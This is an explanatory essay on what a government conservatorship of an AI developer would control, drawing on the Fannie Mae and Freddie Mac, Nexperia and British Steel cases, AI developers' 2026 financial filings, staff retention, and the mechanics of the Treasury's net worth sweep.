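# Government conservatorship of an AI developer: control of its earnings and capital, and the limits of that control

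## Conservatorship and the finances of an AI developer

Conservatorship is a legal process in which a state or a court appoints an outside party, the conservator, to run a company without buying it. The conservator is supposed to restore the company to health and then give it back. The best-known American case began in September 2008, when the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that finance home mortgages. FHFA is still their conservator eighteen years later. According to its *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008), the conservator takes over the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders, while the shares continue to trade at whatever price the market sets.

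A conservator of an AI developer, a company that builds and sells AI models, would decide what the company builds, what it spends and perhaps what happens to the money it makes. As of early December 2026 there is no known case of this, and the nearest events fall well short of it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) reports that the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, and created a voluntary 30-day window for examining frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. It describes the country as "not close to formal nationalization". Financial measures have only been proposed. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would move half the equity of certain AI companies into a public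 fund, and White House talks about government stakes that had produced no published details by July. Arguments about an AI conservatorship therefore rely on what happened to other kinds of company, and on inference from the law and from AI developers' accounts.

### Telling the arrangements apart

A government can gain some control over a private company in several ways, which public debate often confuses. Three questions help distinguish them: who makes the decisions, who receives the surplus (the money left after costs), and who bears the losses.

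| Arrangement | Who makes the decisions | Who receives the surplus | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation | The company's board and managers, within the rules | Shareholders | Shareholders, then lenders |
| Minority shareholding by the state | The board and managers; the state has at most a minority vote | All shareholders, the state included | All shareholders, the state included, then lenders |
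| Conservatorship | The conservator | Shareholders, unless a separate agreement redirects it | Shareholders, then lenders, unless the state has promised to cover losses |
| Receivership | The receiver | Creditors first, from the sale of assets | Shareholders, then creditors |
| Nationalization | The state, as owner | The state | The state, up to what it has put in or guaranteed |

Conservatorship is most similar to receivership, but a receiver winds a company up and pays its creditors, whereas a conservator keeps it going. The U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, which covers Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, lets FHFA act as either one for the purpose of "reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" a company. A conservator under that statute cannot decide on its own to liquidate. FHFA's director would first have to put the company into receivership, which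 needs its own legal grounds.

Nationalization differs from regulation and conservatorship because ownership changes hands. The line between regulation and conservatorship is harder to draw in practice. A regulator that could block every model release would have a conservator's power over one very important decision, but no power over the payroll, the research budget or the bank account. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum and argues that authority over release now matters more than ownership. That is a fair description of the security debate, but it omits the company's finances, and a conservator would have authority over those as well as over releases.

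A U.S. Courts document repeats a definition from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, under which conservatorship serves entities that cannot reorganize in bankruptcy court. An AI developer that is an ordinary corporation can presumably use that court, so the usual reason for a conservator would not apply. A government that appointed one anyway would probably be acting on security or safety grounds, and might well end up running a solvent company with a great deal of cash. FHFA's *Enterprise Capital Requirements*, by contrast, describes conservatorship as a process for stabilizing a "troubled institution".

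### The money terms

An invented company can illustrate the financial terms. All figures are in millions of dollars. The company's balance sheet lists what it owns (assets) and what it owes (liabilities) on a given day.

| Assets | | Liabilities and net worth | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 40 | Loans | 50 |
| Chips and buildings | 60 | Unpaid bills | 20 |
| | | Net worth | 30 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

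Net worth is assets minus liabilities, which is 30 here. Shareholders paid in 22 of it when they bought their shares. The other 8 is retained earnings, the past surplus the company kept.

Over the following year, the company has an income of 50 from customers and costs of 44 for salaries, electricity, rented computing and wear on its own equipment. The surplus is 6. The directors can pay that to shareholders as a dividend or keep it. If they keep it, retained earnings rise to 14 and net worth to 36.

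Net worth is the value of everything a company owns, including its cash, minus what it owes. If the company spends 30 of its cash on chips, it has less cash and more chips, and its net worth that day is still 30. AI developers also rent a lot of chips. If the company instead spends the 30 on a year's rental, the money becomes an expense, and net worth falls by 30 as the company uses the service.

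A capital reserve is the net worth that a company may keep as a cushion against losses. In a profit sweep, an outside party sets the reserve and takes everything above it. If the reserve is 30, a company with a net worth of 36 gives up 6 and begins the next year with 30. If it then loses 35, it finishes the year with a net worth of minus 5, whereas it would have finished with 1 had it kept the surplus. It now owes more than it owns, and somebody has to cover the gap. A state promise to do so is called a backstop. The US Treasury imposed a "net worth sweep" on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2019), the Treasury was by then taking all net worth above $3 billion at each company.

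Common shares usually carry votes and a claim on whatever is left after everyone else is paid. Preferred shares are paid before common shares, and typically have a fixed claim and few votes. Suppose 10 of the 22 came from preferred shareholders, who must get that 10 back before common shareholders receive anything (their liquidation preference). If the company closes at the date of the balance sheet and its assets sell for only 85, lenders and suppliers receive 70, preferred shareholders 10, and common shareholders the remaining 5. Had the preferred claim been 15, the common shareholders would have received nothing, despite their votes.

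### How a frontier developer earns and spends

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. These accounts are the best available evidence on whether a frontier developer has a surplus to take. Customers who pay by use provided 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

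CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Operating costs were $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for computing and infrastructure, so the business lost $1.26 billion before financial items. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives an operating profit of $974 million for April to June, then a loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion for July to September. CNN Chile attributes that loss mainly to $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and high prices, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program.

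The loss came from research on the next models, including salaries, rather than from selling Claude too cheaply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) found that $2.38 billion of the first half's $8.95 billion computing bill went on serving customers, and estimated that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic had 85 cents of every dollar of revenue left after serving costs, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well.

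The size of the surplus is therefore largely a choice. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half. Going by Tom's Hardware's estimate, cutting computing for training, research and internal use by about an eighth would have erased that loss. A conservator could order the cut quickly, but its effect on revenue a year later, once rivals had released better models, is much less certain and can't be determined from the accounts.

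The size of a profit or loss also depends heavily on the measure used. Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. The notes become worth more as the company's valuation rises, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The increase also adds to liabilities, which lowers net worth. When the holders swap the notes for shares, the liability disappears and net worth jumps. A profit sweep based on net worth alone could then take billions of dollars for a quarter in which the company had earned nothing.

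At the other extreme, the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable, citing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Anthropic's own adjusted figure, which excludes items such as share-based pay, is a $4.1 billion profit for the nine months. These are reasonable measures for an investor judging whether the business works, but weaker evidence of a surplus that an outsider could take every year. Staff paid in shares would presumably want cash if the shares lost their appeal, and most of the money in the bank came from investors, so it is paid-in capital, not earnings. At best, the surplus so far is a few billion dollars.

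According to Observer's account of the November filing, Anthropic has signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The amount due that year is slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic's November 2 total of $895.4 billion excludes a further $150–175 billion in estimated payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. Because the company books these costs as the computing arrives, most of them are not yet recorded as liabilities, and a conservator who read only the balance sheet would badly underestimate what the company has promised to pay.

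Much of this spending is also hard to cancel. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave either contract only if the supplier breaks it. A deal with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion is easier to leave, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice from early 2027. A conservator who halted the training of new models would therefore save less than the research budget suggests, unless the law authorizing the appointment allowed the conservator to break contracts or someone else took over the computing capacity.

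OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has no operating surplus. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that sales have since stalled at about $50 billion a year. It also reports about $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade and more than $130 billion on the balance sheet. The two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, so the gap between their sales is only approximate, but the gap between their losses is too wide for that to matter much. A profit sweep at OpenAI today would collect nothing from operations, and a backstop would be expensive.

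### Control without profit, and profit without control

An ordinary common share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, but a company's charter can separate them, as Anthropic's does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class T shares that let a trust of financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of the board, and a single Class F share that gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. Neither class carries any claim on profits. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, have the same economic rights as the shares on public sale but almost no votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

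An outside party can have control of a company, a claim on its profits, both, or neither. Anthropic's trust has control but no claim on profits. The US government holds a minority stake in the chipmaker Intel, which gives it a claim on profits but not control. The government had both at Fannie Mae under the sweep, when FHFA made the decisions and the Treasury collected the money. It has neither at OpenAI.

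Fannie Mae's case shows that control of a company and a claim on its earnings can come from separate sources. The appointment of a conservator transferred control but, by FHFA's own account in 2008, left shareholders with the financial worth of their stock. The Treasury got its claim on earnings through a separate contract that gave it senior preferred stock, which ranks ahead of all other shares. Without such a contract, an AI developer's conservator would have no right to send the state any money, though it could still set the research budget and so decide whether there was a surplus to distribute.

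## What a conservator controls and what can leave

### The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which became law on July 30, 2008, created FHFA to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and gave it the power to make itself their conservator. Both companies were then losing heavily on bad mortgages, and investors doubted that they could raise more capital. FHFA became conservator of both on September 6, less than six weeks after the Act became law.

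The agency first needed any one of the twelve legal grounds listed in the U.S. Code. Most describe a company in financial trouble, for example one that owes more than it owns or is likely to run out of cash. A few concern conduct, such as hiding records from examiners. The easiest to use is consent, which takes only a resolution of the company's board or shareholders. Both boards consented in 2008, and they had good reason to, because the statute protects directors who consent in good faith from liability to shareholders and creditors. None of the twelve grounds mentions national security or a dangerous product, so Congress would have to write new ones before anyone could use a similar law against a financially healthy and unwilling AI developer.

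On appointment, the conservator takes over the powers of the directors, officers and shareholders. It can then run the business, collect what the company is owed, subpoena documents, and take whatever steps are necessary to make the company sound and solvent. Shareholders keep their shares but cannot use them to elect a different board. FHFA can return particular functions to directors and managers by order. Any conservator of a large company would need to do the same, because a regulator's staff cannot make thousands of decisions a day.

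FHFA's director, James Lockhart, used these powers at once. He replaced both chief executives, stopped dividends on the common and existing preferred shares, and ended the companies' lobbying. He wanted the remaining managers and staff to stay, and both companies opened as usual on Monday. The Treasury agreed to fund them under a separate contract. A conservator with the same powers over an AI developer could likewise dismiss the chief executive, pause a training run, postpone a model's release or require its own signature on large payments on the first day.

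The statute also lets FHFA take any authorized action that it considers in the best interests of the company "or the Agency". That last phrase leaves room for orders that serve the regulator's purposes but harm the company. In a law about AI, the same wording might let a conservator hold back a profitable model on safety grounds without having to show that the delay benefits the company.

Suppliers and customers could still undo a takeover by leaving, since many commercial contracts let one side withdraw if the other becomes insolvent or loses control of its affairs. The statute overrides such clauses. For 45 days it also bars nearly everyone from ending any contract with the company without the conservator's consent, except for certain financial contracts and directors' liability insurance. The conservator itself can repudiate contracts. Under such a law, a computing supplier could not cancel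 its contract with an AI developer because of the takeover, but a supplier with an ordinary right to cancel on notice could still cancel once the 45 days ended.

Courts have little room to intervene. The company has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the conservator, and the court must then either order the removal or dismiss the case. Except where the statute provides otherwise, no court may "restrain or affect" what the conservator does unless FHFA's director asks it to. The 30-day right may also be hard to use, because it belongs to the company, and by then the conservator holds the powers of the board that would normally decide to sue.

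### Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch and British governments each intervened at a Chinese-owned manufacturer without buying it. Neither government called its intervention a conservatorship, but both cases are more recent than Fannie Mae's, and in both the owners objected.

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He told parliament there were serious signs that production capacity, money and intellectual property were moving improperly from Nexperia to a Chinese company owned by Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng (Taylor Wessing, 2025). His order barred changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff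 for a year. According to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), he could also block or reverse harmful company decisions while normal production continued. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Act does not spell out those powers.

The minister's order was a veto and did not put anyone new in charge. A week later, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which rules on disputes about how Dutch companies are run, suspended Zhang and appointed a temporary director with decisive authority. It also moved all but one of the company's shares to a trustee. Members of Nexperia's own management had brought the case, and the Dutch government (2025) says it had no part in the decision. However, the court took into account Nexperia's failure to make governance changes it had promised the state. Together, the minister and the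 court had most of a conservator's powers.

Nexperia's new management did not control the company's assembly and testing plant in Dongguan, China. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from that plant, according to the head of the Chinese unit in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. China banned exports from the plant in October, and carmakers soon ran short of chips. The managers in China also stopped taking instructions from Nijmegen. In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accuses them of refusing to pay for wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut), taking the corporate seals that make documents binding in China, and telling customers to pay into unauthorized bank accounts. Even in the Netherlands, the new management was unsure whom it could trust, and it suspended a human-resources employee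 who it thought might be a front for Zhang.

Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 2025, after talks with the Chinese authorities, but the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company. According to Just Auto, the court said the split between the Chinese and other units had severely disrupted the production chain and put deliveries at risk. The Chinese unit meanwhile looked for other sources of wafers, and by September it was rebuilding its own supply chain.

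Nexperia is now effectively two companies. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials accept that Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, and that Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost supply. On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the officials could look for investors and ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them, with fines that Wingtech says could reach €300 million. Wingtech is appealing and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. A court in Dongguan has frozen 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages* reports that Nexperia is suing them for an amount Wingtech puts at $2 billion.

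The Dutch court could move the shares to a trustee with a single ruling, but it could not make a plant in Dongguan ship chips. The intervention stopped Zhang from running the Dutch company but was much less successful at keeping the company together, and it may have hastened the loss of production it was supposed to prevent.

### British Steel

British Steel's most important assets stood on one site at Scunthorpe in Lincolnshire, within easy reach of the British government. Its Chinese owner, Jingye, said in March 2025 that the company was losing £700,000 a day. Jingye turned down £500 million of state support for replacing the site's two working blast furnaces with electric ones, then began consulting on closure. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) reports that officials learned of cancelled and diverted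 orders for raw materials on March 31. A blast furnace that runs out of material and cools is costly and complicated to restart. The business department had neither the budget nor the legal power to attempt a rescue.

The UK Parliament passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in a single day, Saturday, April 12. The Act lets a minister direct a steelmaker to keep specified assets in use. Directions can cover contracts, hiring, payments and the appointment of officers. If the company disobeys or seems likely to, the minister can do anything with the assets that the company could have done, and can enter the site by force. Anyone who ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse risks up to two years in prison.

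This power is narrower than FHFA's, because every direction must serve the continued and safe use of the assets. A minister could not use it to sell the company or redesign its business. It also doesn't give the state a share of profits, although the state can recover its expenses from the steelmaker or its parent group. The Act makes compensation for the owner optional.

The government shut Jingye's representatives out of the site and the company's accounts. British Steel had an interim chief executive by April 14. On April 25 the plant was one day away from falling below its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, but stocks then stabilized. The furnaces kept running, which was the purpose of the intervention, but the company did not recover. The National Audit Office found that production fell short of target almost every week, partly because of old equipment and poor maintenance. By the end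 of January 2026 the department had spent £377 million, nearly all of it on running costs such as wages, energy and raw materials, and only £1 million on investment.

The UK government controlled British Steel without owning it for fifteen months, then nationalized it on July 16, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The government had said beforehand that it could not agree a sale with Jingye on acceptable terms. The intervention had cost £555 million by then, according to Manx Radio. An independent valuer must now decide whether the state owes Jingye anything, DW reports. Jingye said in a statement carried by AAP that the 2025 Act had already taken away its control and all economic benefit from its shares. It also said the government had refused reasonable compensation on the grounds that the company had "no value".

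British Steel ended in nationalization, and Nexperia's officials are looking for investors who might take a majority stake. A likely reason is that somebody has to pay for new equipment and factories. An owner who has lost control has little reason to pay, and an official with temporary control usually lacks the money. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have stayed in conservatorship for eighteen years, but they had the Treasury's financial support and a business that became very profitable.

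### What a conservator of an AI developer would hold

An AI developer can share British Steel's weakness of having valuable assets within one country's reach and Nexperia's weakness of having units abroad. The table applies the powers in FHFA's statute to such a company. Nobody has tried this, so the table's entries are inferred from the law and the two cases.

| | What the conservator would hold | What could still leave |
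|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | Every copy that the company controls | Copies on partners' or foreign servers |
| Code and research records | The files and the legal rights to them | Unwritten knowledge of what works and why |
| Contracts | The company's rights against customers and suppliers | Customers who can simply stop buying, and suppliers with a right to cancel |
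| Bank accounts | Accounts in the home country | Money in foreign accounts, if local managers or courts resist |
| Staff | The power to set pay, assign work and dismiss | Anyone who resigns |
| Foreign units | The parent company's shares and votes in them | The cooperation of local managers, staff and authorities |

A conservator can seize a model's weights more easily than a blast furnace, because it can take control of them by changing who has access to a computer system. The weights are also far easier to take out of the company. Nexperia's Chinese unit took months to rebuild a supply chain, whereas an employee with the right access might copy a model in hours. The conservator's most urgent order would therefore probably concern access to the weights rather than money.

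Foreign units would matter most if they could operate without the parent company. A sales office could do little without the models, but a subsidiary with a copy of the weights, computing capacity and its own customers could carry on much as Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary did, at least until its models fell behind. Whether it did would depend heavily on the host government. An American conservator might well get help from courts in an allied country, but could expect less from a government that saw the takeover as a threat to its own access to AI.

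A freeze on ending contracts does little to protect most of Anthropic's revenue, which comes from customers who pay by use. The freeze does not oblige these customers to send more requests, so those who distrusted the new management could move their work to a rival within days.

Staff are even harder to keep. The 45-day freeze in FHFA's statute, read literally, might also cover employment contracts. But American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer, and a conservator probably could not get useful research from people forced to stay.

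### Why frontier labs may not behave like steel foundries

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that a state could take control of a leading lab and, in doing so, lose what made it worth controlling. The blogger jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, wrote the essay after the US Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026.

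A conservator cannot seize knowledge that nobody has written down, and jhallard argues that AI labs depend heavily on such knowledge. He or she grants that labs resemble heavy industry, since they own or rent huge amounts of equipment, use a great deal of electricity and turn raw material (data) into something that other businesses depend on. Unlike a steel mill, however, a lab has no reliable recipe to follow, and the product it has to match changes every few weeks. Training runs succeed or fail for reasons that staff often cannot explain at first, so much depends on the judgment of a few researchers who have learned by experience what tends to work.

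Those researchers can also leave easily. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a surprising share of the core staff are already rich. They are also hard to replace, even with high pay. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not regained a place among the leading American labs when jhallard wrote.

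jhallard then imagines the government forcing a lab to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain military work. The staff comply but work shorter hours and put more effort into protecting themselves on paper, and the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people resign within a month, probably starting with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. Managers have to reorganize teams around the gaps, which slows projects that had nothing to do with the government. Investors notice and mark the company down. At that point the state has not seized a single chip.

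AI developers pay staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an engineer has options on 10,000 shares at $50 each. If the shares trade at $80, the options are worth $300,000. If the price falls to $45, the options are "underwater" and worth nothing if the engineer has to use them that day. Shares given outright keep some value after such a fall, but they too become a weaker reason to stay. In jhallard's scenario, the fall in the share price sets off a second wave of departures, among people who had joined for the money. By then the lab has lost both kinds of employee, and the government controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

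A conservator could cause the same fall in price more directly than jhallard's government does, by stopping dividends, as Lockhart did at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on the first weekend. The value of AI developers' shares depends on hopes of large future profits, so stopping dividends would do little harm if investors expected the order to end soon, but much more if they suspected that the profits would never reach them.

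jhallard describes the scenario as a thought experiment. The essay offers an insider's judgment of how staff would react, but no data on resignations after a state took over an AI lab. British Steel is weak evidence in the other direction. Its managers made progress in recruiting, including for critical roles, after the government took charge. But that intervention saved jobs that the owner was about to cut, in a town with few comparable employers. Researchers at a successful AI developer would already have good jobs when the conservator arrived and offers from rivals afterwards, so they would see a takeover quite differently.

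### How a conservator could keep the company working

Retention pay is the most obvious way to keep employees. A conservator controls the payroll and could replace lost share value with cash, paid only to people who stay for a year or two. That might well keep the employees in jhallard's second wave, who care about money. It would be less likely to keep wealthy researchers who object to the takeover itself, though their objections might depend on the takeover's purpose. The alignment researchers who would leave over a military order might stay under a conservator appointed to make the company more careful.

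Paying staff in cash instead of shares would also reduce the surplus. Anthropic's adjusted profit of $4.1 billion excludes share-based pay, so replacing $2 billion of that pay with cash would have cut the profit roughly in half. Unless the state paid the bonuses, a conservator would have to give up some of the profit to keep the staff.

The existing models are a better answer to jhallard, at least for a while. They would keep working after the people who built them resigned, and customers would still have reason to pay for them. Serving customers accounts for only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill, so a conservator with a much smaller research staff could earn a wide margin on a finished model, even if commitments to suppliers limited the savings. The margin would not last, since by jhallard's estimate a model loses its place at the frontier within three months and risks falling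 behind what rivals offer within a year.

How much the loss of researchers matters depends on the conservatorship's purpose. A government that wanted to stop a dangerous release, or to keep the weights out of a foreign state's hands, could do so on the first day and might accept losing researchers later. If it wanted the most capable models for its own use, or a share of profits for many years, those departures could make the conservatorship fail. jhallard's argument is convincing for these longer-term goals but much weaker for the immediate ones.

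Governments could also limit where staff go. Many researchers at American labs hold work visas, and jhallard describes how officials could speed up or hold back renewals to steer people toward favored companies. They could use security clearances similarly. Resigning would offer less of an escape if every leading developer were under the same controls. These methods could easily backfire. jhallard thinks interfering with visas might do more damage than seizing data centers, and warns that researchers might move abroad or to open-source projects. Threatening researchers' right to stay in the country is also a poor way to get careful work from them.

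The most serious objection to jhallard's argument, which jhallard also raises, is that every frontier lab is trying to automate its research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, jhallard writes, but one run by 15 executives overseeing automated work would look more like a defense contractor, which governments have long experience managing. Automation has gone further since early 2026, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Nobody knows whether the last few dozen researchers will become replaceable too. If they do, more of a developer's know-how will be in its weights and computing systems, which a conservator can hold, and less in people, who can resign.

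## How a profit sweep works

The Treasury gained its claim on the earnings of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac through funding agreements it signed on September 7, 2008, the day after FHFA became their conservator. FHFA signed for the companies, so federal officials acted for both sides. Four years later, the two agencies rewrote the dividend terms and created the net worth sweep.

### The 2008 funding agreements

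The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion. If a company's liabilities exceeded its assets at the end of a quarter, FHFA could request the difference on the company's behalf, and the Treasury normally had 60 days to pay. The agreements appear in the U.S. Supreme Court *Joint Appendix* for a lawsuit that shareholders filed in 2016.

In return, the Treasury received senior preferred stock in each company with a liquidation preference of $1 billion, and it paid no cash for the stock. Every dollar a company later drew added a dollar to its preference. The stock earned a yearly dividend of 10 percent of the preference, due in quarterly installments. If a company missed a cash payment, the unpaid amount was added to the preference and the rate rose to 12 percent until the company caught up.

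The Treasury also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. These let it buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for a nominal sum and expire on September 7, 2028, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). If the Treasury used them, the other common shareholders would get about a fifth of any payments on each company's common stock. The agreements also included a regular fee for keeping the funding available, but the Treasury never collected it.

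The senior preferred stock carries almost no voting rights, but under the agreements a company could not pay dividends to other shareholders, issue new shares or leave conservatorship without the Treasury's consent.

Other shareholders could still hope for a return under these terms. Once a company had paid the 10 percent, it could keep the rest of its profit and rebuild its capital. If it recovered fully, the Treasury might agree to let it pay dividends to those shareholders again.

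### Borrowing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury

The companies soon needed the money. FHFA's *Quarterly Draws on Treasury Commitments to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2023) lists Freddie Mac's first draw as $13.8 billion in November 2008, followed by $30.8 billion in March 2009. By the end of 2009 the two companies had drawn a total of $110.6 billion. The Treasury doubled its promise to $200 billion per company in May 2009. In December it lifted the limit on draws until the end of 2012, after which a cap would return.

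Dividends grew as the companies drew more money from Treasury. Freddie Mac's liquidation preference was $51.7 billion in late 2009. A 10 percent annual dividend on that amount is about $1.29 billion a quarter, which matches the payments in FHFA's *Dividends on Enterprise Draws from Treasury* (2023).

When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac earned less than it owed in dividends, paying them could push its net worth below zero. The company then drew money from the Treasury to fill the gap, which raised the Treasury's liquidation preference and therefore the next dividend. Freddie Mac (2013) reported $7.6 billion of draws for 2011 and $6.5 billion of dividends paid that year, so the Treasury received dividends equal to most of what it put in.

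The shareholders calculated that about $26 billion of the draws went toward dividends. These circular draws cost the Treasury little at the time because the cash came straight back. But they left a larger preference, higher dividends and, once the cap returned, less money to cover real losses.

### The Third Amendment

On August 17, 2012, the Treasury and FHFA changed the agreements for the third time. From January 2013, a formula replaced the 10 percent dividend:

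**dividend = max(0, net worth − permitted reserve)**

The expression "max(0, ...)" makes the dividend zero whenever the subtraction gives a negative number. With a reserve of $3 billion, for example, a company with a net worth of $2 billion pays nothing. It owes nothing later for that quarter either, because under the amendment no dividend accrues.

Net worth here comes from the balance sheet at the end of the previous quarter, under standard accounting rules. The company cannot count the Treasury's unused funding as an asset, and it does not count the senior preferred stock as a liability. If the stock did count as a liability, a company with a preference of $117 billion would almost never have had a positive net worth to pay out.

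The reserve started at $3 billion per company, and the agencies later changed it several times. The Treasury still promised to cover a negative net worth and suspended the unpaid funding fee while the new formula applied.

### Why the payments did not reduce the balance

The payments counted as dividends, a return on the Treasury's investment, and not as repayment of it. While the Treasury's funding promise lasted, the terms of the senior preferred stock let a company pay down missed dividends and fees that had been added to the liquidation preference, but not the money it had drawn. The promise would end only in a few circumstances, such as when the company had drawn all the money or settled all its liabilities.

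A company that sold new shares for cash did have to use the proceeds to pay down the preference, but it needed the Treasury's permission for the sale.

The company's position was similar to that of a homeowner with an interest-only mortgage whose bank refuses early repayment. The loan stays the same size no matter how much interest the homeowner pays. Under the 2012 terms, the "interest" became everything the company had above its reserve.

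### A worked example

Suppose the state has put 100 into a company that starts with a net worth of zero, earns 4, 10 and 40 over three years, and pays a dividend at the end of each year. The table compares a fixed 10 percent dividend, for which the company draws any shortfall from the state, and a full sweep that permits no reserve.

| Year | Earnings | Fixed dividend | Draw to pay it | Balance owed afterwards | Sweep payment | Balance owed afterwards |
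|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 106 | 4 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.6 | 0.6 | 106.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 40 | 10.66 | 0 | 106.6 | 40 | 100 |

In the first year, the company owes 10 but earns only 4. It draws 6 to cover the shortfall, which raises the balance to 106 and the next dividend to 10.6. In the second year it falls slightly short again, and the dividend rises to 10.66. In the third year it pays the dividend in full and keeps 29.34.

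The fixed dividend brings the state 31.26 over the three years, but 6.6 of that was the state's own money, so its net gain is 24.66. The sweep brings in 54 and leaves the company with nothing. The sweep is easier on the company in the two weak years and much harsher in the good one.

A permitted reserve of 3 would change the sweep payments to 1, 10 and 40. The company fills the reserve once, from its first year's earnings, and all further profit goes to the state.

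Suppose the company loses 20 in a fourth year. Under the fixed dividend, the 29.34 it kept covers the loss and most of the dividend, so it draws only 1.32. Under the sweep without a reserve, it has to draw the full 20. With a sweep, the company no longer draws money to pay dividends, but it may have to draw much more to cover losses.

### The payments of 2013

The largest payments came soon after the new formula took effect. Fannie Mae's *2013 Q1 8K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, puts the company's net worth at $62.4 billion on March 31, 2013. After subtracting the $3.0 billion reserve, Fannie Mae had to pay the Treasury $59.4 billion by the end of June, although it had earned only $8.1 billion before tax in the first quarter.

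The rest of the increase came mainly from a change in how Fannie Mae accounted for taxes. A company that has made losses can often deduct them from later profits and pay less tax. If it will probably earn enough to use the expected saving, it may count that saving as an asset, called a deferred tax asset. Fannie Mae had written down this asset in 2008, when future profits looked doubtful. In 2013 it decided that it would probably use the saving, which added $50.6 billion to its income.

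Freddie Mac did the same later that year. Its reversal added $23.9 billion and led to a payment of $30.4 billion in December.

Neither reversal brought in cash, but the companies had to pay the Treasury in cash, so they had to use money they already held or borrow more. The asset consisted of lower future tax bills, so the government would later lose part of what it received in 2013 through lower tax revenue.

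The original write-downs had also helped cause the draws. The shareholders estimated that the lost tax assets had reduced the two companies' reported net worth by $100 billion by the end of 2011. The companies drew cash from the Treasury to fill the gap, then paid cash back when the accountants reversed the write-downs. These payments did not reduce the recorded draws. After its December payment, Freddie Mac had paid slightly more in dividends ($71.345 billion) than it had drawn ($71.336 billion), but the Treasury's liquidation preference was still $72.3 billion.

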